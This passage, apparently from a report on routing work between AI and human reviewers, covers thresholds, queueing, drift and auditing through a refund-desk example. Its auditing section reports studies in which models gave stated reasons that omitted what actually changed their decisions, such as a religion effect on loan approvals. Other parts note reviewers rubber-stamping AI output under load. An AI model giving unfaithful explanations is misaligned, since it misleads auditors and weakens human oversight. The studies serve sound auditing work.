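People may answer differently when they can see the AI's estimate, and a threshold set at their average accuracy doesn't account for this. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measure the effect directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). The task is to decide whether statements are true or false. For each statement, the AI gives a calibrated probability x that the statement is true. They define V(x) as the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly.

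An AI acting alone calls a statement true if x is above 0.5 and false if it is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The AI should decide whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

At x = 0.9, for example, the AI alone is right 90% of the time, so involving a person who sees its estimate is worthwhile only if that person is right more often. A person who used the estimate sensibly would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy its answer. When V(x) is lower than x, people are giving the AI's estimate too little weight.

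To measure V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 online participants in July 2024 to check 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and saw an estimate from GPT-4o, which had no web access. When the AI's estimate was completely uncertain (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, the AI alone was more accurate than people who could see its estimate.

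The researchers used these results to set a policy in which people decide the statements inside that range and the AI decides the rest. In September 2024 they tested it against four alternatives on a new group of participants, who each judged statements under all five policies. The predictions in the table come from the first experiment, and the time is averaged over all statements, including those the AI decides.

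| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Tested accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
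| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements, and the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate. That policy also beat having people decide everything with the AI's help by 2.6 points, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's estimate on the statements they still decided added only 0.2 points, which could be chance, and increased the time they spent by a quarter. Some of that extra time came from sending people a slightly wider range of statements. On this task, deciding whether a person or the AI should handle each statement mattered more than having them work on it together.

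A more complicated router could have done only slightly better than the policy with two fixed cutoffs. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible result from combining each person's stated probability with the AI's was 75.3%, only 0.4 points higher.

The study also supports part of Fügener's explanation. Statements that participants called certainly false were true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's estimate would raise it by only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite in professional radiologists, who judged their own information well but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do. If so, studies of crowd workers probably underestimate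 how well trained reviewers would delegate.

### What a better AI changes

Once researchers have measured V(x), they can estimate the best division of work for a newer AI without repeating the human experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
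| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best division beat the AI alone by 2.3 points with GPT-4o, but with Sol the gain is only 0.4 points after rounding. The best division still gives people about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the range, where people are barely better than the AI. Requiring people to make every decision would now lower accuracy by 3.4 points.

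These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably above 86.4%, and some of the remaining human advantage may not be real.

The policy also ignores the cost of people's time. At the refund desk's prices, sending 13.9% of items to people would cost an average of about $0.56 per item, while a gain of 0.4 points would save $0.16. To include the cost of a review, the desk could subtract R/E, or 0.10, from V(x). People would then decide only statements whose estimates are very close to 0.5, where their 62% accuracy is just enough to justify the cost.

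### When scores fail to find the AI's errors

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on a wider range of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They used 1,586 questions from eight sources, including graduate-level science, long reading passages, fact-finding and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Several people without special training also answered each question. The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952.

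The AI alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of people got 49.9% right. The best routing reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is consistent with no real gain.

People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which puts the ceiling at about 78%, lower than in the image experiment. Routing captured less than a twentieth of the gap between the AI and the ceiling, while a threshold in the image experiment captured more than three quarters. The lower ceiling doesn't explain this difference. Routing captured so little because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right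 answers from wrong ones. Those questions include the only source on which people did better than the AI, by 83.3% to 81.7%.

Xu and colleagues tried four routing rules. The simplest used a person's answer whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. The other three also used the person's confidence, so someone had to answer a question before the router could choose between the two answers. Rules of this kind gave the best results. The final answer came from the AI on 93% to 99% of questions, but this understates the human work, because people also have to answer questions for which the router then uses the AI's answer. A fair test should count every answer a person gives, including the ones the router discards.

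The results were somewhat better on the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident. Routing beat both the AI and people on these questions when the researchers analyzed individual answers, but not when they analyzed majority votes. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on these questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, but nearly all of the reliable improvement came on questions the AI already got right. Questions are sent to people so that they can catch the AI's mistakes, and this kind of help can make people more accurate without making them much better at doing so.

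The participants also lacked the expertise for some of the work. People without special training correctly answered 12.5% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. A hospital or law firm would send its hard cases to specialists, who might be right on many more of the cases that the AI gets wrong.

### Learned routers against plain thresholds

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) points out that a plain threshold takes no account of the person's ability. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out when this matters by studying chains of models in which a model that uses less compute passes some items to one that uses more. They show that this problem is closely related to deferring to an expert. As in learned deferral, the best rule compares the two models' chances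 of being right.

A threshold matches that rule at every number of reviews only if ranking the items by the AI's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by the AI's advantage over the person. The orders are the same if the person is equally accurate on every item, because the AI's advantage is then its chance of being right minus a fixed number. They differ at the refund desk, where reviewers are far better at damage claims than at missing-parcel claims with the same score.

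Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which a threshold can do badly, and in their tests a router trained afterwards did significantly better in all three. In the first, the second decider is a specialist who is good at only some items, as the refund reviewers are. In the second, the labels are unreliable. A similar problem arises when an item has no clear answer. If neither the AI nor a reviewer can do better than guess on a parcel claim with no courier record, a threshold sends it to the reviewer first and wastes $4. In the third, the items have changed since training, which can make the AI's scores misleading. But on many ordinary classification tasks, they found the plain threshold highly competitive.

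They also prove that the loss from sending an item to the wrong party is proportional to the difference between the two parties' chances of being right, after allowing for the cost of asking. A router can therefore send many items to the wrong party without much harm, as long as the two are nearly equal on those items. The refund desk would gain more from finding one class of claims that reviewers often get wrong than from refining the estimates for all the others.

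Direct comparisons with people or simulated experts are less clear. Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training with 2,000 images gained nearly eight points over another learned router, so the result doesn't show how much a learned router gains over a bare threshold. They attribute the gain partly to training one network instead of two when data were scarce. In the river study, a learned predictor tied with Chow's rule, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the predictor didn't learn about reviewers' errors.

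A learned router may also perform poorly because of how it was trained. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) shows that earlier ways of training a classifier and router together can fail to find a good pair even when one that makes no errors exists. It also proves that finding a good pair is computationally hard in general, even for linear models. A tie between a learned router and a threshold therefore doesn't prove that no better router exists.

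The training data can also mislead a router. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) note that companies often can't supply the records that learned deferral needs. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds that real operations employ several experts because one person can't handle the volume. A router trained on the team's pooled decisions would miss the differences between these experts.

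Even complete records can lead to inaccurate predictions if people will work under different conditions. Agarwal and colleagues used answers from people without AI help to predict how accurate people would be when shown a three-level AI rating. For statements the AI rated likely false, they predicted 61% accuracy, but people who saw the rating were right on 73% of them. A company that plans to show reviewers the AI's estimate should therefore collect its training records from reviewers who can see it.

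### Information that only the person has

People can be most useful on items where they have information the AI lacks, but this also makes those items hard to route. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that a router must be able to identify the items on which each party is better. A score that is calibrated on average may not be enough. If the person's advantage depends on information the router doesn't have, the router generally can't make the best choice on every item.

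Suppose the refund desk has 1,000 claims scored at 0.80, and half of the customers have already phoned the company. Reviewers can listen to the calls, but the router can't detect which claims have one. Reviewers are right on 99% of the claims with calls and 65% of the others, for an average of 82%. That is below the 90% at which a review pays for itself, so the router leaves all 1,000 claims to the AI, at a cost of $8,000. If it could send reviewers only the claims with calls, the total would be $6,200.

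This case is easy to solve because the company can include in the router's input whether a call exists, without including the recording. The problem is harder when a doctor has known a patient for years and can't list what they have noticed. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that a router with a detailed enough model of an expert's knowledge might make the expert unnecessary. A router may therefore be least able to find the cases where people have most to add, so a company may want to let people claim items themselves.

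### When the choice of router matters

The refund manager can run a pilot to find out whether a better router is worth building before paying for one. A senior panel establishes the correct decision on 1,000 recent requests, and reviewers decide all of them under normal working conditions. The manager then counts the requests that the AI got wrong and the reviewers got right. If there are very few, no router will be much more accurate than the AI alone.

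A perfect router would send reviewers only the 835 requests a week that the AI gets wrong. If reviewers got 97% of those right, this would save about $29,200 a week compared with full automation. The 0.87 rule saves $15,000, so better routing could add at most $14,200. Much of that gain is unachievable because nobody can tell in advance which of the requests scored at 0.80 are wrong.

To see how much of the rest a company could get, the manager should compare requests that have similar scores. If reviewers are about equally accurate on all of them, the threshold is already close to the best rule. A learned router or a more detailed written rule is worth considering if reviewers are above the break-even level on some kinds of request and below it on others, and the router can tell those kinds apart. Where the AI's scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, as on Xu's deception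 questions, changing the threshold won't help much, and the company needs another signal, such as the type of item or a second check.

The pilot is large enough to reveal big differences like these, but too small to choose between two good routers. Suppose that on 5% of requests, only one of the two routers leads to the right decision. The desk would then need about 4,000 requests with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in accuracy, and about 25,000 to detect a 0.4-point difference. If the manager can't collect that many, the written rule is the safer choice.

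## Adjusting the division when queues grow or reliability changes

A threshold chosen in a pilot suits the weeks when the pilot ran. Afterwards, the number of requests rises and falls while the team stays the same size, and the accuracy that each score corresponds to can change. Either change can make the refund desk's threshold of 0.87 wrong, even though the formula that produced it still holds.

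### What waiting adds to the cost of a review

The formula q − R/E puts the cost of every review at $4. That covers the reviewer's time, but each request sent to a busy team also makes other requests wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before anyone starts on an item:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S,

where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, S is the average time the team takes per item, and c² measures how much that time varies (0 if every item takes equally long). The first factor explains why queues can grow so suddenly. It is 4 when the team is 80% busy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

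The refund team can do 2,000 reviews in a 40-hour week, or one every 1.2 minutes. Suppose requests arrive at random, c² is 1, and each hour a customer waits costs the company $0.50 in goodwill.

| Reviews a week | Average wait | Total waiting that one more review adds | Full cost of that review | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 5 minutes | 0.5 hours | $4.24 | 0.86 |
| 1,800 | 11 minutes | 2 hours | $4.99 | 0.85 |
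| 1,900 | 23 minutes | 8 hours | $7.99 | 0.77 |
| 1,980 | 2 hours | 200 hours | $104 | None (no review is worth it) |

At 1,900 reviews a week, one more review adds about eight hours of waiting in total, spread over many customers. Economists call this a *shadow price*, the loss elsewhere from using one more unit of a limited resource. Reviewing a request scored at 0.80 is worth at most $6.80, so on these figures the desk should stop at about 1,880 reviews a week and leave 6% of the team's time free. The earlier plan to use all 2,000 reviews left out the cost of waiting. A manager who sends idle reviewers requests until they are fully busy would raise the desk's total cost.

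A long wait can also make a review useless. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time people have to reverse the action. If no operator can respond within that time, the system treats the action as denied. This is a sensible default when an agent tries to delete customer records, because the records stay in place. It works less well for refunds, because it can deny customers money they are owed.

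### Types of drift

Staff will notice a long queue but may miss *drift*, which happens when changes over time in the items, the AI or the people make an allocation worse than it was when the company set it.

| What changes | Example | Effect under the 0.87 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of items | A new product brings more unusual requests, which the AI correctly scores at 0.60 | More requests go to people and the queue grows |
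| The accuracy behind a score | A new courier's records confuse the AI, but its scores stay high | The AI keeps requests it often gets wrong, and the queue stays the same |
| The AI | The supplier replaces the model | Scores, accuracy and the queue can all change on the same day |
| The reviewers | They tire during the day, or learn to read courier records | Reviews catch fewer errors, or more, and the queue may not change |

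AI can also increase the number of items. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, considers settings where anyone can submit material and AI makes submitting easy. It argues that review exists in name only once the volume stays above what reviewers can handle. A refund desk could face this if customers start using AI to write claims.

Reviewers' accuracy can change a lot. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In a separate set of image labels, Mou and colleagues found nine crowd workers who passed the attention checks but were over 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session. If refund reviewers' accuracy fell from 97% to 90%, the best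 threshold would fall from 0.87 to 0.80, and reviewing a request scored at 0.80 would no longer save anything.

### A drift case at the refund desk

Suppose the AI's true accuracy on the 1,500 requests it scores at 0.95 falls to 0.80, but the score doesn't change. The 0.87 rule still leaves these requests to the AI, which now gets 300 of them wrong each week instead of 75. The 225 extra errors cost $9,000 a week. Reviewers see the same requests as before, so the manager can't detect the problem from the queue.

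If someone discovers the change and corrects the score to 0.80, the rule will assign 1,500 more requests a week to people, raising the total from 2,500 to 4,000. The team can review only 2,000 a week. If the router sent them all, the backlog would grow by 2,000 a week, and after four weeks a new request would wait four weeks for review.

| Response | Weekly cost, leaving out delay |
|---|---|
| Keep the rule and the scores as they are | $28,800 |
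| Correct the scores but keep to 2,000 reviews | $28,800 |
| Correct the scores and pay for 1,500 more reviews | $24,600 |
| Restore the AI's accuracy | $19,800 |

The first two rows are equal because a review saves $2.80 on any request where the AI is right 80% of the time, so moving reviews from one group of such requests to another gains nothing. Learning about this drift therefore saves money only if the company adds reviewers or repairs the AI. If the AI's accuracy had fallen to 50%, correcting the scores would save $14,000 a week without any new staff, because the team could move its 2,000 reviews to the requests the AI handles worst.

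The $9,000 may also be an underestimate if mistakes create more work. If each of the 225 extra errors led to a complaint that took as long to handle as two reviews, the complaints would take the time the team needs for 450 of its 2,000 reviews.

### A threshold that follows the queue and the AI

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev work out the best response to both problems. Their controller takes as inputs the queue, the AI's current reliability and each task's risk score. It sends a task to a person if the expected cost of leaving it to the AI is at least the cost of a review plus the shadow price of one more task in the queue.

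They set a threshold on risk and send tasks above it to people. If the risk score is the chance of an error, a risk threshold of 0.30 is the same as a confidence threshold of 0.70, so one falls as the other rises. They prove that the best threshold, expressed as confidence, falls as the queue grows, which keeps people free for the riskiest tasks.

The best threshold also rises when the AI becomes less reliable, but the proof of this needs an extra assumption. A less reliable AI is a reason to send more tasks to people. It also probably means a crowded queue while the problem lasts, which is a reason to save reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev assume that the first effect is larger for every task, including the safest. A manager can't easily check this, because the shadow price comes from solving the model. In the paper's own simulation, drift adds nothing to the cost of a task with zero risk,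 so the assumption could hold only if drift never raised the shadow price. The simulated threshold still moved in the predicted direction, which suggests that the result may hold in more cases than the proof covers.

They also prove that no policy is safe beyond a certain load. Suppose the refund company forbids the AI to decide any request on which its true accuracy is below 0.87. People must then review 2,500 requests in a normal week and 4,000 in a drift week. A team that can review 3,000 a week will keep up on average if drift occurs less than a third of the time. If drift occurs more often, either the backlog grows without limit or the AI decides requests the company has ruled out, however the threshold is adjusted. Even a team that keeps up on average could have a backlog for months, because ten straight weeks of drift would leave 10,000 requests waiting.

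This is theory, and it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or tire. It also assumes that the controller immediately detects any change in the AI's reliability, whereas the difficulty in the refund case is that nobody knows when such a change happens.

Wang and Rachev tested three policies in a simulation with ten tasks a minute and five reviewers, who can each do 1.2 a minute. (The paper gives their combined capacity as 7.5 a minute, but 5 × 1.2 is 6.)

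| Policy | Average cost | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Threshold follows the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Threshold follows the queue and the AI's reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% |

The simulation doesn't show that a moving threshold beats a well-chosen fixed one, because the 55% saving was measured against a bad fixed threshold. That threshold left an average of only 0.22 tasks with the reviewers, so they were busy less than 5% of the time. With the paper's own parameters, standard queueing formulas give a cost of about 23 for a fixed confidence threshold of 0.70, which is lower than all three results. The comparison between the two moving thresholds is more useful. Adjusting for the AI's reliability as well as the queue lowered the cost by only 3.5% but reduced severe errors by almost half.

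*Learning When to Automate* covers the case where the company doesn't already know how well the AI and the staff perform. Its controller turns the chatbot on for a type of task only when that type's human backlog, multiplied by the chatbot's estimated success rate and a weight for urgency, passes a set level. Otherwise the task goes to a person. Because this threshold depends on the backlog, it can't be converted into a confidence threshold. The controller uses deliberately optimistic estimates for types the chatbot has rarely tried, so that the chatbot is used often enough to reveal its actual success rate. The paper proves that the average loss per task from having to learn shrinks toward zero.

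Two assumptions limit the controller's use at a refund desk. The first is that success rates never change, so it can learn them but isn't designed for drift. The second is that the chatbot's failures are obvious and every failed task goes to a person, but a wrongly approved refund looks just like a correct one.

### What overloaded reviewers do

Reviewers also adjust by themselves, whatever the router does. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team in which AI drafts all the work and a reviewer decides which drafts to check. The reviewer estimates the chance that a draft contains an error and checks it only if that chance is above

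θ/(κK),

where θ is the shadow price of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the cost of an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer checks only drafts with a higher chance of error.

In their example, the number of drafts stays the same but risky ones become more common. The extra checking lengthens the queue, and the cutoff for checking rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9% (in terms of confidence, it falls from 0.894 to 0.671). A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would get a check before the change but not after it.

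Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that scrutiny falls just when it matters most. This is true for a draft of any given risk, but their figures imply that the share of drafts that get some checking rises from about 75% to 90%, because many more are risky. The checks are shorter, however. In the model, a reviewer stops once the remaining chance of an error falls to the cutoff, so a checked draft still has a 33% chance of being wrong, compared with 11% before.

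The model isn't backed by data. In it, reviewers use their limited time as well as they can, so the result doesn't depend on their being lazy or tired. If the model is right, telling reviewers to be more careful won't help much, and the company has to give them more time or less work.

Field data from software development fit part of this prediction. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer and pull requests per reviewer both roughly doubled. Although the goal concerned only output, within months of the announcement automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes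 without comment.

The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat. Lighter review may have been enough for this code, or the defects may take longer to appear. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and because it covered a single company, other changes there may have contributed to the result.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code from 224 organizations, people reviewed pull requests less often when these showed signs of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come from the habits of a few prolific people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can continue for a long time before any visible failure.

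### Routers that follow the reviewer's accuracy

A router can send reviewers fewer items if they tire, but ordinary learned deferral can't do this because it treats a person's accuracy on a given item as fixed. Mou and colleagues built a router that also receives, with each new item, a record of whether the expert was right on the last item it sent them, if someone has checked that answer. They compared it with an ordinary router that learned from the same data without information about time.

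| Task | Ordinary router | Router with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling photos (accuracy with three annotators) | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Detecting hate speech (accuracy under three patterns of drift) | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |
| Reading chest X-rays (ranking score in two patient groups) | 0.792, 0.774 | 0.836, 0.806 |

The ranking score is the chance that the system rates an X-ray with a given finding above one without it. The experts in all three tasks were simulated. For the photos, their accuracy followed that of real annotators, and the gains were similar when the researchers used the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the drift seen in a study of radiologists to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain there is probably too large.

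The memory contributed little on the photo task. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the router lost at most 0.36 percentage points. It had already learned from training when each annotator tended to get worse. A simpler version, with a separate setting for each position in the session, did about as well. A refund manager might therefore get much of the benefit from a written schedule that sends reviewers fewer borderline requests late in the day. Feedback helped more when the expert changed in a way the router hadn't seen in training. It added as much as 0.58 points during a temporary drop in accuracy.

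Mou and colleagues also point out that the router gets an expert's results only on the items it sends them, so if it sends very few, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies the same restriction, in which the learner gets feedback only on the option it chose. The router could solve this by occasionally sending the expert an item it would otherwise keep. Without such tests, an expert who had one bad week could permanently lose a class of work. Mou and colleagues add that experts should be able to override the router, and that companies shouldn't use its records of individual accuracy to monitor staff.

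### How the three designs respond

A human-set rule stays the same until somebody changes it. In the drift case it loses $9,000 a week until somebody notices, and in a busy week it keeps adding to the backlog. Once the manager knows what is wrong, though, they can correct it by editing one number, and everyone can see the edit.

AI proposals suit changes that last for weeks. If the AI has recent requests with known correct decisions, it can notice that the 0.95 group has become less accurate and propose a new rule, which the manager can study for two hours. Proposals don't suit a queue that doubles in an afternoon, because approving a new threshold every hour would mean 40 decisions a week. Most would be routine, and Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests that people become less careful with repetition.

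Automatic routing can respond within minutes, but only to what it measures. A router that adjusts to queue length would do nothing in the drift case, because the queue doesn't change. If someone then corrected the scores, the queue would grow, and the router would lower the threshold and send the same requests back to the AI. The manager would see a short queue and quick replies, and might not learn that the AI was still deciding requests that it gets wrong 20% of the time.

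### Adjustment within limits that people set

A company can combine these designs by letting software adjust the division within limits people set. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026), people fix the share of items that each person or AI handles, and software learns which items to give to whom. Wu, Kher and Smyth prove that the best rule subtracts a fixed shadow price from each party's expected accuracy and gives the item to whoever has the higher result. With one person and one AI, if the AI is right with probability p and the person with probability q, the item goes to the person when p is below q minus the difference in their shadow prices (the person's minus the AI's). This threshold has the same form as q − R/E, except that the price comes from the limit on work instead of from wages.

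The software sets the penalty for choosing each party by keeping a counter. If a person's share is 20%, their counter goes up by 0.8 when they get an item and down by 0.2 when they don't, but never below zero. A higher counter makes the software less likely to choose them. In tests with images, text and tables of data, this method made fewer errors than random assignment at every split tested. One test paired a human annotator with an image classifier. However, random assignment is easy to beat, and the software received the correct answer immediately after each decision, which rarely happens at a refund desk.

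The researchers note an advantage of fixing the shares: everyone with a share keeps getting items, so the software keeps measuring how well each of them does and is less likely to miss a reviewer's recovery. The disadvantage is that a person must get their share even in a week when the AI would do better on all of it.

A range is more flexible than an exact share. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) set lower and upper limits on the person's share, such as 55% and 65%, and penalize the router during training when it goes outside them. Within the range, routing depends partly on how many items the person has already done. The method did better than four other deferral methods on four image datasets, at every division of the work. But the people were simulated, and on one dataset their accuracy could fall from a peak of 80–100%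 to 40–50%. Accuracy fell much less steeply among the radiologists reading mammograms, so real gains would probably be smaller.

At the refund desk, the manager could let the software lower the threshold from 0.90 to as little as 0.75 as the queue grows, and raise it again as the queue shrinks. Requests over $500 would always go to a person. People review 2,500 requests a week at 0.90 and 1,000 at 0.75, so a team that can review 2,000 can clear a backlog at the lower threshold. If the queue keeps growing at 0.75, the software alerts the manager, who chooses between overtime, slower replies and more errors. A full week at 0.75 would cost $22,600, compared with $19,800 when the team does 2,000 reviews. If the scores are right, automatic adjustment can lose at most the difference of $2,800 a week, and the finance director can approve that limit in advance.

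The range doesn't protect against wrong scores. In the drift case, even a threshold of 0.90 leaves the AI all the requests it scores at 0.95. The manager needs a separate estimate of the AI's current accuracy, which requires people to check some of the requests the AI decided alone. When that estimate falls, the software could immediately send the affected class of requests to people, up to a set number of reviews, and ask the manager to confirm the change. Returning the class to the AI is less urgent, so it can wait for the manager's approval.

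## Auditing how the work was divided

Checking some of the requests that the AI decided alone shows whether its accuracy is falling. These checks are also part of a wider audit, which a colleague in finance, an outside firm or a regulator may carry out months later. The auditor needs to know why any given request went to a person or to the AI, whether that followed the rule in force at the time, and whether a different allocation would have worked better for the desk as a whole.

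### What to record

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Why did this request go where it did? | The request as the router received it; the AI's score; the versions of the rule, the router and the AI model; the queue length, if the router used it |
| Did the desk follow the rule in force? | The text of each rule version, its dates and who approved it; who decided the request; any override, with a name and a reason |
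| Would another allocation have done better? | The AI's answer and the reviewer's answer; the correct decision, if anyone established it; the cost of the review; the request's chance of a random check |

When a request goes to a person, the desk can easily lose the AI's answer, because nobody acts on it. Overrides need their own entry in the log. If a reviewer takes a request away from the AI and the log contains only the reviewer's name, the auditor can't tell whether the reviewer made a deliberate exception or the router failed. The log should also record the model version, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ widely in how often they escalate.

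The log should also record what the software did, which may differ from what someone configured. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analyzed 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents on invented financial tasks. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) as zero, although the software had never sent that setting. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults.

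The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk, but a refund desk probably isn't. Six months is too short to compare this year's rule with last year's, so a company may want to keep its records longer if data protection law allows.

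### Replaying a decision

The auditor replays a decision by running the saved request through the old rule or router and comparing the result with the log. The auditor can replay a written rule exactly. If a $120 request had a score of 0.84 and the rule at the time set the threshold at 0.87, the request should have gone to a person. The auditor can repeat this for a year of requests and list every one that went to the wrong place.

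The replay doesn't explain why the AI gave a score of 0.84, and asking the AI again may produce a different number. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' failures, says that the outputs of models hosted by a supplier can vary even at a temperature of zero, because rounding depends partly on how many requests the supplier processes together. The paper therefore reports how often a replay matches the original. The desk should save each score when the AI produces it.

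For a learned router, the desk has to keep the trained model, its inputs and the code that prepared them. If the router keeps learning, the desk needs a copy of the model from each update. If the router uses the state of the queue or reviewers' recent accuracy, the desk also has to save those values for every request. The auditor can then reproduce an allocation and change one input at a time to see what alters it. This takes longer than reading a rule, and it can miss an influence nobody thought to test.

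An agent that decides for itself when to escalate is even harder to replay. In Khatchadourian's tests, agents examined 50 invented compliance alerts and chose whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate each one. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same choice in all three runs on 82% of the alerts, and Claude Opus 4 did so on 72%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model running locally, made the same choice in all eight runs on every alert, though its choices weren't necessarily correct. These are old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

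Runs that end with the same label can also differ in whether the agent escalated to a person. In a separate task, Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but it called the tool for escalating to a person in only one. An auditor who compared only the labels would have missed this difference, so the log has to include each action the agent took and its result.

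### The reasons a model gives

An auditor has reason to doubt an agent's written explanation of why it escalated a request. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) showed seven models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one respect. They then looked for differences that changed the models' decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason.

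When Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 loan applications, it approved those that mentioned a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it gave the applicant's debts relative to income as the reason for rejecting one application, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so an auditor reading one file would have no reason to suspect a problem. Most effects in the study were a few percentage points, though, and the stated reasons may have been accurate in many other decisions.

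A model's stated reasons contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how another model would decide a case, with and without that model's explanation of its decision in a similar case. Across the 18 models whose decisions were predicted, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of steering it into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer into the men.

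The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit something that changed a particular decision. It is less clear whether better models give better reasons. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. Each doubling in model size went with a 12-point rise in how often the edit worked. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones.

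An auditor can test the stated reason. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models which option they had ruled out and what information it lacked, then added that information and had them choose again. With three models choosing among four options, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Rastogi couldn't confirm the effect with three other models, or when the original three chose among six options. In the six-option test, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was added to the option the model had criticized than when it was added to one the model hadn't mentioned.

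The auditor therefore needs a control. Suppose the refund agent writes that it escalated a claim because the courier record was missing. The auditor can add a courier record to a copy of the claim and run the agent on it several times, then do the same with an irrelevant document as the control. If only the courier record stops the escalation, the stated reason probably mattered. The test requires the original model, which is another reason to note the version and find out how long the supplier will keep it available.

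### What an approval log leaves out

When an AI proposes an allocation, the log shows who approved it and when, but not what that person considered. An auditor can't infer this from a high approval rate either, like the one for Claude Code's prompts.

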